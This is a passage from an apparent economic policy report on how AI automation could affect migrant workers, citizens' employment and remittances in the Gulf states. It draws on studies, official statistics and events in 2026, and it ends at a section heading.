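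Employers in Bahrain now pay end-of-service money to the state insurer in monthly instalments, according to Lexis Middle East (2024). They used to keep it until the worker left, so workers could lose it if the company failed. Oman plans to replace end-of-service pay with a compulsory savings scheme for foreign employees, according to PwC's *Social security alert GCC Q1 2026* (2026). These reforms would help workers after any layoff, including one caused by AI, but the money is for past service and doesn't increase the longer someone is out of work.

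Some migrants have no real employer to claim from. On a so-called free visa, a company or individual sells a visa allocation to a migrant, who then looks for work independently. A taxi driver in Kuwait told Human Rights Watch (2026) that he paid his sponsor 70 dinars a month under this arrangement. If he lost his passengers to driverless taxis, no employer would have dismissed him, so he would get no notice period or end-of-service pay.

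### How the threat of departure keeps pay low

A migrant who must leave the country when a job ends cannot easily refuse a pay cut. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a change in UAE law. Before 2011, a migrant whose contract had expired needed a certificate of no objection from the old employer to move to another firm. Without it, the worker had to renew the contract or leave the country for at least six months. From January 2011, workers no longer needed permission to change employers at the end of a contract, though they still needed it during the contract.

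In *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015) compared migrants whose three-year contracts ended before the reform with those whose contracts ended after it. The workers had signed these contracts long before anyone seriously discussed the reform, so the expiry dates were effectively random. The economists matched payroll records for 427,265 workers, many of them in construction, with government contract data.

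After the reform, pay rose by about 11% in the three months after a contract expired. In each of those months, workers became about four percentage points less likely to leave the UAE. They also became more likely to stay with the same employer, even though they were now free to change employers. The share who changed employers each month more than doubled but remained below 1%. Most of the raises therefore came from employers who wanted to keep their staff.

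Naidu and colleagues explain this with monopsony, the power that an employer has over pay when workers have few other places to go. In the simplest version of the theory, a worker's wage depends on the value of what one more worker produces (the marginal product) and on ε, the percentage by which a firm's supply of workers grows when it raises pay by 1%:

wage = marginal product × ε ÷ (1 + ε)

If workers leave at once for slightly better pay, ε is very large and the wage is close to the marginal product. Naidu and colleagues estimate that migrants earned about 56% of their marginal product before the reform, implying an ε of about 1.3, and up to 73% after it, implying an ε of up to 2.7. If a worker's marginal product hadn't changed, an 11% raise would have lifted the share only to 62%, so 73% looks more like an upper limit than a typical result.

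New migrants did worse. Firms hired fewer people from abroad and started them on lower pay, partly because they were keeping more of their existing staff. The study leaves out domestic workers and counts some people who moved to the UAE's free zones as having left the country.

This power allows employers to pass on losses from AI without dismissing anyone. Suppose software lets a firm do the work of six clerks with three. The six now compete for three jobs, and each will have to go home if they don't get one. The firm can therefore offer less than before, and those who stay will bear part of the loss.

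The right to change employers raised pay in 2011 because other firms wanted the same workers. It would help less if every accounting department in Dubai bought similar software within a year or two, because a clerk who lost their job would find few other firms hiring.

Like a levy, better pay would make robots somewhat more attractive to employers but would barely change the case for office software.

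### Who lost work in earlier shocks

After the Second World War, Switzerland and West Germany recruited large numbers of foreign workers on temporary permits, an arrangement similar to the Gulf's. The recession that followed the 1973 oil price rise had very different results in the two countries.

Swiss employment fell by almost 8%, but the unemployment rate stayed below 1%. About 80% of the lost jobs had belonged to foreigners whose permits required them to leave, so most of the job losses did not add to Swiss unemployment. Some of the remaining unemployment also went unrecorded. Switzerland had no compulsory unemployment insurance until 1977, so many people who lost their jobs had no reason to register.

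In West Germany, the foreign workforce fell from 2.6 million to 2.1 million between 1973 and 1980, according to *2nd Phase (1973–1979)*, a timeline of German migration policy. Yet the number of foreign residents rose by at least half a million. The timeline gives an increase from 3.5 million to 4.5 million but calls it 12.3%. These figures don't match, because a 12.3% rise to 4.5 million would have started from about 4.0 million.

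West Germany stopped recruiting migrant workers in 1973, and more and more migrants put off going home after comparing conditions in their home countries with those in West Germany, according to Korte's *Labor Migration*. The authorities tried to push them out by restricting work permits and treating them worse when awarding unemployment benefits. Many stayed anyway, and unemployment became high among Turkish and Yugoslav workers. National unemployment rose from about 1% in the early 1970s to 9% in the mid-1980s, according to Soltwedel and Trapp's *Labor Market Barriers*. They attribute part of the rise to a growing labour force, as more women looked for work and a larger generation reached working age.

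Switzerland's success in sending workers home didn't last either. In the recession of the early 1990s, its unemployment rate rose from less than 1% to 5.2%. By then more foreigners had permanent permits, and those who lost their jobs had unemployment insurance. *When Can Liberal States Avoid Unwanted Immigration* uses the two countries to challenge the idea that liberal democracies are inherently unable to stop temporary workers from settling. The comparison suggests that the claim about flexibility holds in the Gulf only if migrants' rights are kept weak. As migrants gain secure residence, more of the loss from automation will stay in the country where it occurs.

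Gulf states have kept much more control over who stays. When Dubai's property market crashed in 2009, many migrant building workers lost their jobs and therefore their right to remain. Citizens weren't fully protected, since unemployment among Gulf nationals rose after the 2008 financial crisis.

The effect of the fall in oil prices from 2014 is harder to isolate. The number of foreign workers in the Gulf dropped by nearly a fifth between 2015 and 2021, according to Migration Information Source, but higher fees, deportations and Covid-19 all contributed. The departure of migrants from Saudi Arabia between 2017 and 2019 led to only a brief rise in employment among Saudi citizens, and nearly 30% of Saudi women who wanted work were still unemployed around 2020.

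Covid-19 is the clearest example of a shock in which a government protected citizens but not migrants. In Bahrain, an estimated 55,427 migrants lost their jobs between early 2020 and early 2021. The government spent about 320 million dinars from the unemployment fund on the wages of around 100,000 citizens in private firms, but excluded migrants, who had paid into the same fund. Many of the dismissed migrants were owed months of wages and became irregular residents, according to *Bahrain's migrants pay into unemployment funds but rarely access benefits*. In April 2026, a parliamentary committee backed a bill to use the fund for private-sector wages again, according to Lexis Middle East's *Bahrain* (2026).

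| Shock | Migrants | Citizens or national unemployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland after 1973 | Departures absorbed about 80% of lost jobs | National rate stayed below 1% |
| West Germany after 1973 | Half a million fewer workers by 1980, but more residents | National rate rose from about 1% to 9% by the mid-1980s |
| Dubai, 2009 | Many building workers lost their jobs | Citizens' unemployment rose across the Gulf after 2008 |
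| Oil price fall, levies and Covid-19, 2015–21 | Nearly a fifth fewer foreign workers in the Gulf | Almost 30% unemployment among Saudi women around 2020 |
| Covid-19 in Bahrain | About 55,000 lost their jobs | The state covered the wages of about 100,000 citizens |
| Iran war, 2026 | 16,000 fewer foreign workers in Saudi Arabia in the second quarter, excluding domestic workers | Saudi rate was 6.4% in early 2026, before most of the war's effects |

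### The Iran war of 2026

The war that began in late February 2026 is the largest recent test of what migrant workers in the Gulf do when work becomes scarce. Iran fired nearly 3,000 drones and missiles at the UAE, and tourism and air travel suffered across the region.

*Indians forced to return home as Iran war rocks Gulf economy* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that about 984,000 Indians flew home between the outbreak of the war and mid-April. That is equal to about 11% of the roughly nine million Indians that the article counts as working in the Gulf, but it does not measure how many lost their jobs. The total includes students and other travellers. Some passengers were escaping danger, and some were probably taking their normal leave. The total also doesn't subtract those who later came back.

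Population and workforce figures, however, show only small or brief declines. *'No other option'* (Oman Observer, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 residents left Dubai in March, but that the city's population had reached 4.73 million by July, more than before the war. Martin (2026), in *Saudi's expat workforce shrinks for the first time*, reports that the number of foreign workers in Saudi Arabia, excluding domestic staff, fell by 16,000 in the second quarter. This was the first fall in more than two years, but it was less than 0.2% of that workforce.

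Many people may have lost income even though these changes were small. Hospitality workers in the UAE told Human Rights Watch that companies were making staff use up their holidays or take unpaid leave until further notice. One chef said three or four people were working where 25 to 30 had before. Those on unpaid leave kept their company housing but had to buy their own food. A manager at a labour supply company in Bahrain said three clients had told him to halve the pay of more than 400 workers. Human Rights Watch spoke to only 38 migrants, so the interviews show how employers cut costs but not how often.

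Unpaid leave shifts more of the loss to the worker than dismissal does. UAE law requires an employer who can't provide work to keep paying the agreed wage, and it lets a worker take unpaid leave with the employer's approval. In practice, a worker whose permit is tied to the employer may have little choice but to accept it. Because the contract continues, the employer avoids notice pay, postpones end-of-service pay and doesn't have to buy a ticket home, and the worker can't claim unemployment insurance. One worker said his employer was encouraging him to go home at his own expense while fares were extremely high.

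Other employers changed how they paid people. NDTV's *Trying To Survive*, which draws on New York Times reporting, describes an Egyptian saleswoman in Dubai who went from a fixed salary to commission after the tourists disappeared. It also describes a Filipina domestic worker who lost her job in March, when the Russian family that employed her left Dubai, and was still looking for work four months later. Official statistics would count both women as residents, and the saleswoman as employed.

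Insurance payments offer a rough measure of how many people lost their jobs outright. *UAE Labour Market* (2026), a statement by the labour ministry (MoHRE), says the UAE scheme paid about 350 million dirhams in 2024 and 2025 combined. Gulf News puts the running total at 512 million by the end of June 2026, though its opening sentence wrongly gives that figure as the amount for one half-year. The difference suggests that the scheme paid about 162 million dirhams in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the average for the previous four half-years. Growing enrolment may explain some of the increase.

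Even so, the scheme reached few people. If the average claimant received only 5,000 dirhams, 162 million dirhams would cover about 32,000 workers in a country with 10 million. The scheme excluded domestic workers and, in effect, anyone on unpaid leave.

Many migrants stayed because leaving would have been worse. A shop worker in Dubai told reporters that she earned ten times what she could in the Philippines. Others had borrowed to get to the Gulf, and a Nepali chef said a job like his usually cost between $2,000 and $2,700 to get.

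The UAE also temporarily waived fines for some people who had overstayed. It gave them until 9 July to find a new legal status or leave, according to EY's *UAE cancels waiver of overstay fines* (2026). Dubai's population in July may therefore still have included people without work who would normally have left.

### When the jobs do not come back

In a war or a pandemic, employers and migrant workers both have reasons to wait for work to resume. A hotel that expects its guests to return keeps its cooks nearby on unpaid leave, and the cooks accept this because they expect to be paid again. Automation removes that expectation, so a firm that has replaced its bookkeepers has no reason to go on housing them, and the bookkeepers gain little by waiting.

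It also weakens the protections that Gulf states have introduced. Three months of insurance can support a clerk until the next clerical job, if one exists, but that is too short to learn a new occupation. The Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence recommends retraining, counselling and unemployment insurance for workers whom AI affects, and Yuan recommends retraining and a better safety net. But a migrant with 60 days to find an employer can't finish most courses, and few employers would sponsor someone who is still learning.

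The centre's point about high turnover is stronger, because firms may be able to automate without dismissing many people. Suppose a company employs 100 migrant clerks and a fifth of them leave each year. If it stops replacing them, it will have 80 after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three. The company could shift almost half of its clerical work to software in those three years without a single layoff, and the people who lose out would be those abroad whom it would otherwise have hired.

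The company can avoid dismissals this way only if AI spreads slowly enough and people keep leaving. If it wanted to halve its clerical staff in one year, 20 clerks would leave on their own and it would have to dismiss about 30. Departures may also slow when recruitment stops, as they did in West Germany, because workers who leave may not be allowed back. If only a tenth of the clerks left each year, 73 would remain after three years, and the company would have to dismiss 22 to reach 51.

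Unlike West Germany, Gulf governments can end a migrant's right to stay soon after the job ends, but more people would probably still stay on illegally. A migrant with debts and poor prospects at home might choose casual work without a permit over going home. Saudi Arabia has already tightened its record-keeping. Employers there must deregister foreigners whose work permits have expired or who stay absent for more than three months after the end of June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Saudi Arabia clarifies Qiwa contract limits and expat cancellation rules*. Deregistration makes the company's records more accurate but doesn't ensure that the worker leaves the country.

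When migrants leave, the host country also loses what they spent on rent, food and phone contracts, a loss that neither study of Qatar includes. If 1,000 clerks each spent 250 dinars a month locally, their departure would cost landlords and shop owners, some of them citizens, three million dinars a year. Companies might offset part of this loss by spending some of their savings from automation locally, but they could also invest the money abroad.

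The flexibility also doesn't extend to citizens, who can't be sent home when they lose their jobs. Qataris hold roughly a quarter of the jobs in Qatar most at risk from automation.

### Have layoffs caused by AI begun?

The war and weaker construction appear to have caused the 2026 job losses described so far, and there is no good evidence that AI contributed. Human Rights Watch and NDTV link the layoffs and pay cuts they describe to lost customers and cancelled projects. The fall in Saudi Arabia's foreign workforce was led by construction, where AI software can do little and robots are still rare. Saudi Arabia had also begun scaling back some of its largest building projects before the war.

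An individual case can make AI's role look larger or smaller than it is. One of the people in NDTV's account is an Indian accountant, and accounting is among the occupations that AI could affect most. He and his colleagues lost their jobs because their catering company had no business left. But if the company recovers and buys accounting software before it rehires, it may need fewer accountants. Some of the job losses would then be permanent because of AI, even though they would appear to be due to the war.

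AI could also have reduced migrant employment without layoffs, if firms stopped recruiting clerks or let contracts expire. New work permits by occupation would be more useful evidence of this than the total number of foreign workers or the total paid in insurance, neither of which would show it. If permits for waiters and hotel cleaners recovered after the war while permits for bookkeepers and call-centre staff kept falling, AI would be a likely cause, though employers could also have moved the office jobs abroad.

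## How citizens are protected and where protection fails

Gulf citizens who already work for the government are unlikely to lose their jobs to AI, because the state can keep paying them even if it no longer needs their work. Younger citizens who would have been hired next are at greater risk, as are citizens in private offices whose employers need fewer of them. Young people and women already had the most trouble finding work in 2025 and 2026, though there is no good evidence yet that AI was the cause.

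### Who pays for each protection

Governments pay public salaries mainly from oil, gas and investment income, which doesn't fall when software replaces office workers. A state that relied on income tax would lose revenue just as more people needed help.

A wage subsidy keeps a citizen in a private job by paying part of the salary. Suppose a Saudi clerk earns 5,000 riyals a month and software could do the work for 3,000. An employer that pays the full salary would save money by buying the software. If the state pays half the salary, the clerk costs the employer only 2,500 and keeps the job. But if the price of the software falls to 1,000, the state would have to pay more than 4,000 to keep the clerk cheaper than the software.

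Unemployment benefit often comes from workers' contributions, including those of migrants. In Bahrain, contributions from migrants' pay helped cover citizens' wages during the pandemic. The amount migrants paid into the unemployment fund between 2018 and October 2020 equals about 18% of what the government took from it for those wages.

The unemployment benefit is modest. In Bahrain, it is capped at little more than half of median pay in the lowest-paid industries, and it stops after nine months. Citizens also receive subsidies and public services whether or not they have a job. These make unemployment easier to bear but don't replace a salary.

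| Protection | Who pays | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public job | The state | Citizens who have not been hired yet |
| Wage subsidy | The state | Jobs that software can do for less than the employer's share of the wage |
| Unemployment benefit | Workers, and in some schemes employers or the state | Losses that last longer than the benefit |
| Hiring quota | The employer | Citizens the firm no longer needs to meet the quota |

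### Keeping clerks after automating their work

Suppose a ministry employs ten citizens to process applications and pays each 1,600 dinars a month, close to the average for Kuwaitis in government. It then buys software that does half of their work for 500 dinars a month.

| Choice | Yearly cost (dinars) | Citizens who lose their jobs | Paid time no longer needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No software | 192,000 | 0 | None |
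| Buy software and dismiss five clerks | 102,000 | 5 | None |
| Buy software and keep all ten | 198,000 | 0 | Half |

Keeping everyone costs the state 96,000 dinars a year more than dismissing five people. The ministry's budget hardly changes, because it already included the salaries, and unemployment doesn't change. In Saudi Arabia's labour force survey, a person who did one hour of paid work in the week counts as employed, according to the General Authority for Statistics' *Labor Market Statistics*. A clerk with only half a day's work to do therefore still counts as employed.

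The public gets a better service for the 96,000 dinars if the clerks use the time to clear a backlog or help people with complicated cases. If they have nothing to do, they are in the same position as a clerk whom a private firm keeps only to fill its quota, except that the state pays. Their lack of recent experience would matter if the government later cut staff.

A ministry can also protect citizens by dismissing migrants first. In Oman's public sector, the number of citizens rose by 4.0% in 2024 while the number of foreigners fell by 3.2%, according to Oman Observer. But citizens already held 90.2% of the jobs, so the sector has few migrants left to replace. Qatar and the UAE, which have too few citizens to fill their public posts, could automate much more before citizens' jobs were at risk.

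### What governments have automated so far

The UAE has announced the most ambitious plans. In April 2026 it set a target to move half of government sectors, services and processes to AI agents within two years. In November the cabinet approved a strategy that adds targets to train 80,000 federal employees and to at least halve the time that government operations take (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*). An older strategy aims to use AI in all services and data analysis by 2031 (Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation, *Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Labour Market Operations and Services in the UAE*, 2025).

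The government presents this as a way to get more from its staff. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge, said training would give the 80,000 employees the productive capacity of 800,000, Aletihad reports. At that capacity, the government would have to produce ten times as much to keep them all busy. If it produced only twice as much, 16,000 people could do the work. The tenfold figure is a goal and probably exaggerated, but even doubling capacity would leave many employees with spare time unless the government gave them more work.

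Some of that time will go into checking the agents. A federal "control tower" records what the agents do and how they reach decisions, and both AI systems and employees audit the records, according to خليل (2026), in *عمر العلماء*. This creates work for people, but probably for fewer than the agents replace, since AI systems do part of the auditing.

Measured results are narrower than these plans. The UAE labour ministry, MoHRE, uses AI to check passports, contracts and photographs for work permits. It reports that review time per transaction fell from about ten minutes to less than one, and that the system has processed more than 11 million transactions automatically. Saving nine minutes on each would total 1.65 million hours, or about 900 years of full-time work. The actual saving may be smaller, because older software might have handled some of those transactions anyway.

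These results measure transactions and minutes, so they don't show whether the ministry employs fewer people. It may have moved some staff to work that AI can't do alone. Its inspectors made about 212,000 workplace visits in the first half of 2026, and AI helped choose where they went. To measure the effect on jobs, the ministry would need to publish the number of citizens and migrants in each occupation before and after it introduced the system, and the number it hired each year.

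Automation may affect staff members' careers before it eliminates any jobs. According to Aletihad, the UAE will link AI training to promotions, appointments and performance reviews. An older clerk who struggles with the new systems could keep the job but no longer be promoted.

### How the loss reaches younger citizens

A government that never dismisses anyone can still shrink its workforce by hiring fewer people. Suppose a ministry employs 3,000 citizens, each of whom stays for 30 years. About 100 retire each year, and the ministry hires 100 graduates to replace them. If AI lets it manage with 20% fewer people, it can cut those 600 jobs by hiring nobody for six years. The existing staff keep their jobs, but 600 younger citizens miss out on being hired.

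Because citizens hold government jobs for decades, even a small cut in staff requires a large cut in hiring. Migrant clerks leave their jobs much sooner, so a private firm can employ fewer of them while still hiring a few.

Governments may also slow hiring without stopping it. Suppose 6,000 citizens are waiting for public jobs, another 6,000 join them each year, and ministries fill 6,000 posts a year. The average wait is about a year. If ministries fill only 4,000 posts a year, the queue grows by 2,000 a year and doubles to 12,000 after three years. Someone who joins the queue then will wait three years at that rate of hiring.

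Kuwait already has a queue for government jobs. In mid-2025, 6,863 unemployed Kuwaitis were registered with the commission that handles public-sector applications, according to Arab Times' *Over 12,000 Kuwaitis are looking for employment* (2025). About 72% of them had been registered for at least six months. Most people on Kuwait's waiting lists are in their twenties, according to The Times Kuwait. Interest in private work is growing, but about two thirds of the 21,667 citizens who registered as jobseekers during 2025 still preferred a government job.

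Existing staff can bear some of the loss through their pay. If a government freezes a salary of 1,600 dinars for ten years while prices rise by 2% a year, the salary loses 18% of its value, falling to about 1,310 dinars in today's money. A freeze is politically easier than dismissals, and it spreads the cost over everyone on the payroll, including nurses and teachers whose work AI has not replaced.

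Private firms have taken in many of the young citizens whom governments no longer hire. People Matters' *Oman’s private sector drives Omani employment growth as jobs rise 8.6%* reports that the number of Omani citizens in private jobs grew by 8.6% in the year to June 2026, while government employment was largely stable. That is about 35,000 more jobs. *Labor Market Dynamics in Oman*, an IMF paper by Tabti and Troug (2025), estimates that the country needs more than 220,000 jobs for citizens over eight years, or about 28,000 a year. Oman is therefore creating enough jobs for now, but it has little margin if AI slows private hiring.

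In Saudi Arabia, some of the largest gains in citizens' employment in 2025 were in administrative and support services, according to Jadwa Investment. Not all of these jobs are easy to automate, because the category includes travel agencies and leasing companies as well as clerical work. But quotas have placed many citizens in office jobs, and preparing citizens for other work would be slow. Georgetown University notes that new education and training programmes typically take five to ten years to show results. A student who starts an office administration course in 2026 may graduate after employers have automated much of the work it teaches.

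### Evidence from other countries on first jobs

The best-known evidence that AI reduces hiring of young people comes from a US study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the payroll company ADP. In the August 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people use AI mostly to automate work, and employers adjusted the number of workers more than their pay.

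The economists compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at some employers can't explain the result. But US technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Both could have hurt young programmers in particular, although the pattern remained when the economists excluded technology firms.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. By contrast, it found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on either by the end of 2024, and it ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The two studies are compatible, because an employer can keep its current staff's pay and hours steady while hiring fewer beginners. Both used data from before the AI agents of 2026, so they may understate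 current effects.

The US pattern of fewer beginners and few losses among experienced staff probably also applies to Gulf governments, which find it even harder to dismiss citizens. The 13% figure doesn't apply, because Gulf ministries don't have to make a profit and sometimes hire people to keep them out of unemployment. Private firms also have a reason to hire young citizens even if AI could do the work, because they need citizens to meet quotas. Migrants hold most private jobs, so many of the beginners Gulf firms stop hiring will be people in India or the Philippines.

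AI has not yet stopped the growth in Saudi citizens' private employment. Private firms added 56,500 Saudis in the second quarter of 2026, bringing the total to a record 2.65 million, according to الاقتصادية's *وظائف قياسية للسعوديين وبطالة 6.5% قرب الأدنى رغم توترات المنطقة*. However, the total can rise even while employers hire fewer beginners for office jobs.

### Which citizens are already out of work

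The table covers the three Gulf states where unemployment among citizens has been most serious. Saudi Arabia's rates for all ages are for the second quarter of 2026, and its youth rates are for the first quarter. Bahrain's rates are for 2025, and Oman's are for June 2026.

| State | All | Women | Men | Young people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.5% | 9.6% | 4.8% | Women 20.4%, men 13.8% (ages 15–24) |
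| Bahrain | 5.6% | 8.9% | 2.7% | 24.5% (ages 15–19) |
| Oman | 2.4% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 13.2% (ages 15–24) |

الاقتصادية gives the Saudi rates for men and women the other way round. That must be a mistake, because it reports that the men's rate rose by 0.6 points to 9.6%, but it was the women's rate that stood at 9.0% a quarter earlier. The earlier rates and the figures for young Saudis come from Ata's *Saudi unemployment falls to 6.4% in Q1 2026*. Bahrain's figures come from People Matters' *Bahrain unemployment rate falls to 5.6% as more citizens enter workforce*, and Oman's from Oman Observer's *7.1% of general education diploma holders are job-seekers* (2026).

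Oman's unemployment rates probably look low because they include migrants. Government and private firms employ about 835,000 Omanis, so a 2.4% rate among citizens would mean about 20,000 jobseekers, but Gulf House, a research group, counts 85,300 unemployed Omanis.

Young people have the highest unemployment rates in all three countries. That is normal almost everywhere, since young people are looking for their first jobs, but it means a slowdown in hiring would hurt a group that already struggles. Some stop looking, and then they no longer count as unemployed. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, unemployment among Saudis fell from 7.8% to 7.5%, yet the share of working-age Saudis with a job also fell, from 47.4% to 45.3%. Unemployment fell because a smaller share of Saudis were working or looking for work. If AI discouraged young citizens from looking for office jobs, the unemployment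 rate could fall in the same way.

Women are especially vulnerable because they are more likely than men to be looking for work and, in Saudi private firms, to hold office jobs that AI could replace. Government hiring also matters a great deal to them. In Kuwait, women appear to hold about 57% of government jobs, based on figures up to early 2025 in GLMM's *Kuwait*.

It is less clear that citizens with only secondary schooling will suffer first. They depend on clerical work that needs no degree, and AI can do much of that work. But most unemployed citizens have more education than that:

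- In Kuwait, 55% of the 33,615 jobseekers who had been registered with the manpower authority for more than six months in May 2026 had university degrees, and about 12% had only finished secondary school, based on figures from Ghaleb (2026), in *33,615 Kuwaitis waiting for jobs since six months*.
- In Bahrain, 78.2% of unemployed women had bachelor's degrees in 2025, up from 62.8% in 2016.
- In Oman, the rate was 7.1% for people with higher-education diplomas, which rank below a degree, and 3.4% for those who had only finished secondary school. Among women with bachelor's degrees, it was 12.4%.

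The Omani comparison may be misleading, because employed migrants lower the unemployment rate most at the levels of schooling where they are most numerous. The Kuwaiti and Bahraini figures are shares of the unemployed, so they partly reflect how many citizens now go to university. Graduates may also be able to wait longer for a government job because their families support them. Even so, a degree evidently doesn't guarantee a job, and young women with degrees in administrative subjects may be as vulnerable to AI as men who left school at 18.

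### Which governments can afford to keep protecting citizens

Protecting citizens costs the largest share of GDP in countries with the lowest GDP per citizen. The table uses the GCC-Stat and Kuwaiti workforce figures given earlier and assumes the state pays a tenth of working citizens $30,000 each a year. GCC-Stat has no matching figure for the UAE.

| State | Working citizens | A tenth of them | Yearly cost |
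| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.2 million | 420,000 | $12.6 billion |
| Oman | 890,000 | 89,000 | $2.7 billion |
| Kuwait | 430,000 | 43,000 | $1.3 billion |
| Bahrain | 255,000 | 25,500 | $0.8 billion |
| Qatar | 125,000 | 12,500 | $0.4 billion |

Saudi Arabia has about 34 times as many working citizens as Qatar, but its economy is only about six times as large. Bahrain has twice as many working citizens as Qatar but an economy about a fifth the size, and Kuwait has half as many as Oman but a larger economy. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE also have very large state investment funds. However, most of the UAE's oil and wealth belongs to Abu Dhabi, and the poorer emirates depend on its support.

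Government finances in late 2025 mostly fit this division. The World Bank (2025) expected Qatar's budget surpluses to remain strong, while Saudi Arabia's deficit was widening and Bahrain had high deficits and debt. Kuwait is wealthy but was also under some fiscal pressure, which a new law was meant to ease by allowing the government to borrow.

Kuwait's problem is its already high spending on public jobs. The government employed 397,165 citizens in June 2026, according to GPA. At an average of 1,602 dinars a month, their salaries cost about 7.6 billion dinars a year, or roughly $25 billion. If AI took over a tenth of their work and nobody left, the state would spend about 760 million dinars a year on time it no longer needed. Kuwait can probably afford that, but doing so would go against the IMF's advice to make government jobs less attractive.

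The Iran war showed that a high income per citizen isn't always secure. The World Bank made its forecasts before the war closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Kuwait and Qatar export nearly all their oil and gas. Their investment funds can cover a temporary loss of income, but if a long closure coincided with widespread automation, the two countries would have to draw on savings for both.

The less wealthy states rely more on private employers. Bahrain's government promised every registered jobseeker three job opportunities in 2025. By the end of the year, 18,657 people had received them, but only 4,746 citizens had found work through the vacancies it advertised under the scheme. Saudi Arabia depends on quotas to reach its new target of 5% unemployment among citizens by 2030.

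This makes citizens in those states more vulnerable to AI in two ways. Their governments have less money to compensate them, and more of them work for private firms that might need fewer office staff. A Kuwaiti clerk's salary depends mostly on the state's oil income, while a Saudi clerk's is more likely to depend on an employer who would save money by automating the job if the quota allowed it.

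## What the losses mean for families and countries of origin

When a migrant in the Gulf loses a job, a family in Nepal, Kenya or the Philippines may lose most of its income within a month. Naufal, in *Navigating the AI Revolution* (2025), warns that AI could reduce remittances, the money migrants send to their families, but finds the data too limited for a robust estimate. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 war, the pandemic and a 1997 exchange-rate shock in the Philippines.

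### One family's budget

A five-star hotel in Abu Dhabi sent Arun Rai, a Nepali chef, home on unpaid leave in March 2026, costing him about 7,000 dirhams ($1,900) a month, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Gulf job opportunities are narrowing for Nepalis* (2026). Nearly seven months later he was still waiting for a call and felt unable to take another job because the hotel had not let him go.

The table shows what would happen to a similar cook who lost the job for good after six months. It combines figures from several people:

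- The cook earns what Rai earned.
- He sends home $1,160 a month, the amount a Kenyan hospitality worker in Doha sends in The Star's *Gulf conflict strains global remittances*.
- He borrowed $2,350 to get the job. Another Nepali chef put the usual price at $2,000 to $2,700.
- He could earn $420 a month at home, because Filipinos in the Middle East earn four to five times as much as at home, according to Arab News' *No work, no pay* (2026).

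The loan terms are assumptions: interest of 2% a month and repayments of $200.

| Dollars a month | In the Gulf | Home, with a job | Home, without a job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker's pay | 1,900 | 420 | 0 |
| Money that reaches the family | 1,160 | 420 | 0 |
| Loan repayment | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Left to live on | 960 | 220 | −200 |

Even if the cook finds work at home immediately, the family has 77% less to live on and one more person to feed. He still owes nearly $1,400, more than three months' pay at home. He would have repaid the loan if he had kept the Gulf job for 14 months. The newest recruits therefore have the most to lose, and in the UAE they also get the least compensation.

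Recruitment debt could also grow. Shah (2026), in *Outflows Of Pakistani Workers to the Gulf States Declined by One-Third*, points out that recruitment costs may rise if the Gulf needs fewer workers while just as many people want to go. The same fee is also harder to repay when jobs are shorter. A $2,350 fee comes to about $65 a month over a three-year contract, but about $390 a month over six months.

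If AI replaced a bookkeeper, the family would lose money in the same way, but with less hope that the employer would call back.

### Why unemployment figures miss the loss

Rai still has a job on paper and lives in Nepal, so a UAE survey would not count him as unemployed. If the hotel had dismissed him, he would no longer be part of the UAE's workforce.

Suppose a country has 200 citizens and 800 migrants in its workforce, and only ten people, all citizens, are unemployed. The unemployment rate is 1%. If 100 migrants lose their jobs, the rate rises to 11% if they stay to look for work, but only to 1.1% (10 ÷ 900) if they leave.

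A labour survey in Nepal might count a returning worker as unemployed but might not record that the lost job was in Abu Dhabi. New approvals for Nepalis to work abroad fell by 52% after the war began, and nobody knows which of the people who stayed home would otherwise have gone.

### How much money is at stake

Migrants in the six Gulf states sent home an estimated $124 billion in 2024, according to The Star. Arab News' *GCC tops global remittance outflows at $161bn* (2026) reports a GCC-Stat figure of $161 billion for 2025, up 13.6% from the year before. That implies about $142 billion for 2024, so the two estimates probably count different transfers.

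Of the countries in the table, Nepal depends most on remittances from the Middle East. The figures for Nepal, Bangladesh and India are Gulf remittances as a share of GDP, from the World Bank's *Oil shocks, remittances, and growth*. Pakistan's is an Asian Development Bank figure for the whole Middle East in 2021, from The Daily Star's *War threatens Bangladesh remittance inflows*. The Philippine figure is about 1.7%, because remittances are about 10% of GDP and the Middle East supplies 17.1% of them, according to PortCalls' *ADB lowers PH growth forecast due to oil price, remittance impact*.

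| Country | Remittances from the Gulf or Middle East, as a share of GDP |
| --- | --- |
| Nepal | nearly 10% |
| Pakistan | 5.6% |
| Bangladesh | about 3% |
| India | about 2% |
| Philippines | about 1.7% |

India receives the most money. DW's *Iran war puts South Asia's Gulf remittances at risk* (2026) reports that the Gulf sent India nearly $40 billion in 2024, or 38% of its remittances. But 38% of UN DESA's (2025) total of $137 billion is $52 billion. Nepal Economic Forum's *Impact of the Iraq Invasion of Kuwait on Foreign Migrants* also puts the amount at about $50 billion, which suggests that the 38% is right and the $40 billion is too low.

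Kerala and other Indian states that send many workers to the Gulf depend on remittances from there much more heavily than India as a whole. If a state produced 4% of India's GDP but received 20% of the country's Gulf remittances, those remittances would equal about 10% of the state's output, making it as dependent on the Gulf as Nepal is.

About 8% of migrants in Qatar hold jobs at risk of replacement by AI software. If the same share applied across the Gulf, and those workers sent home average amounts, about $13 billion a year in remittances would depend on their jobs. This figure indicates only the order of magnitude. Office workers earn more than labourers and may send more home, but some have their families with them and spend their pay locally.

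The World Bank estimates that around 90% of South Asian migrants in the Gulf are low-skilled, so in the long run robots threaten the incomes of more of their families than office software does. The families of low-skilled migrants also have the least savings.

### Why remittances rose while hiring fell

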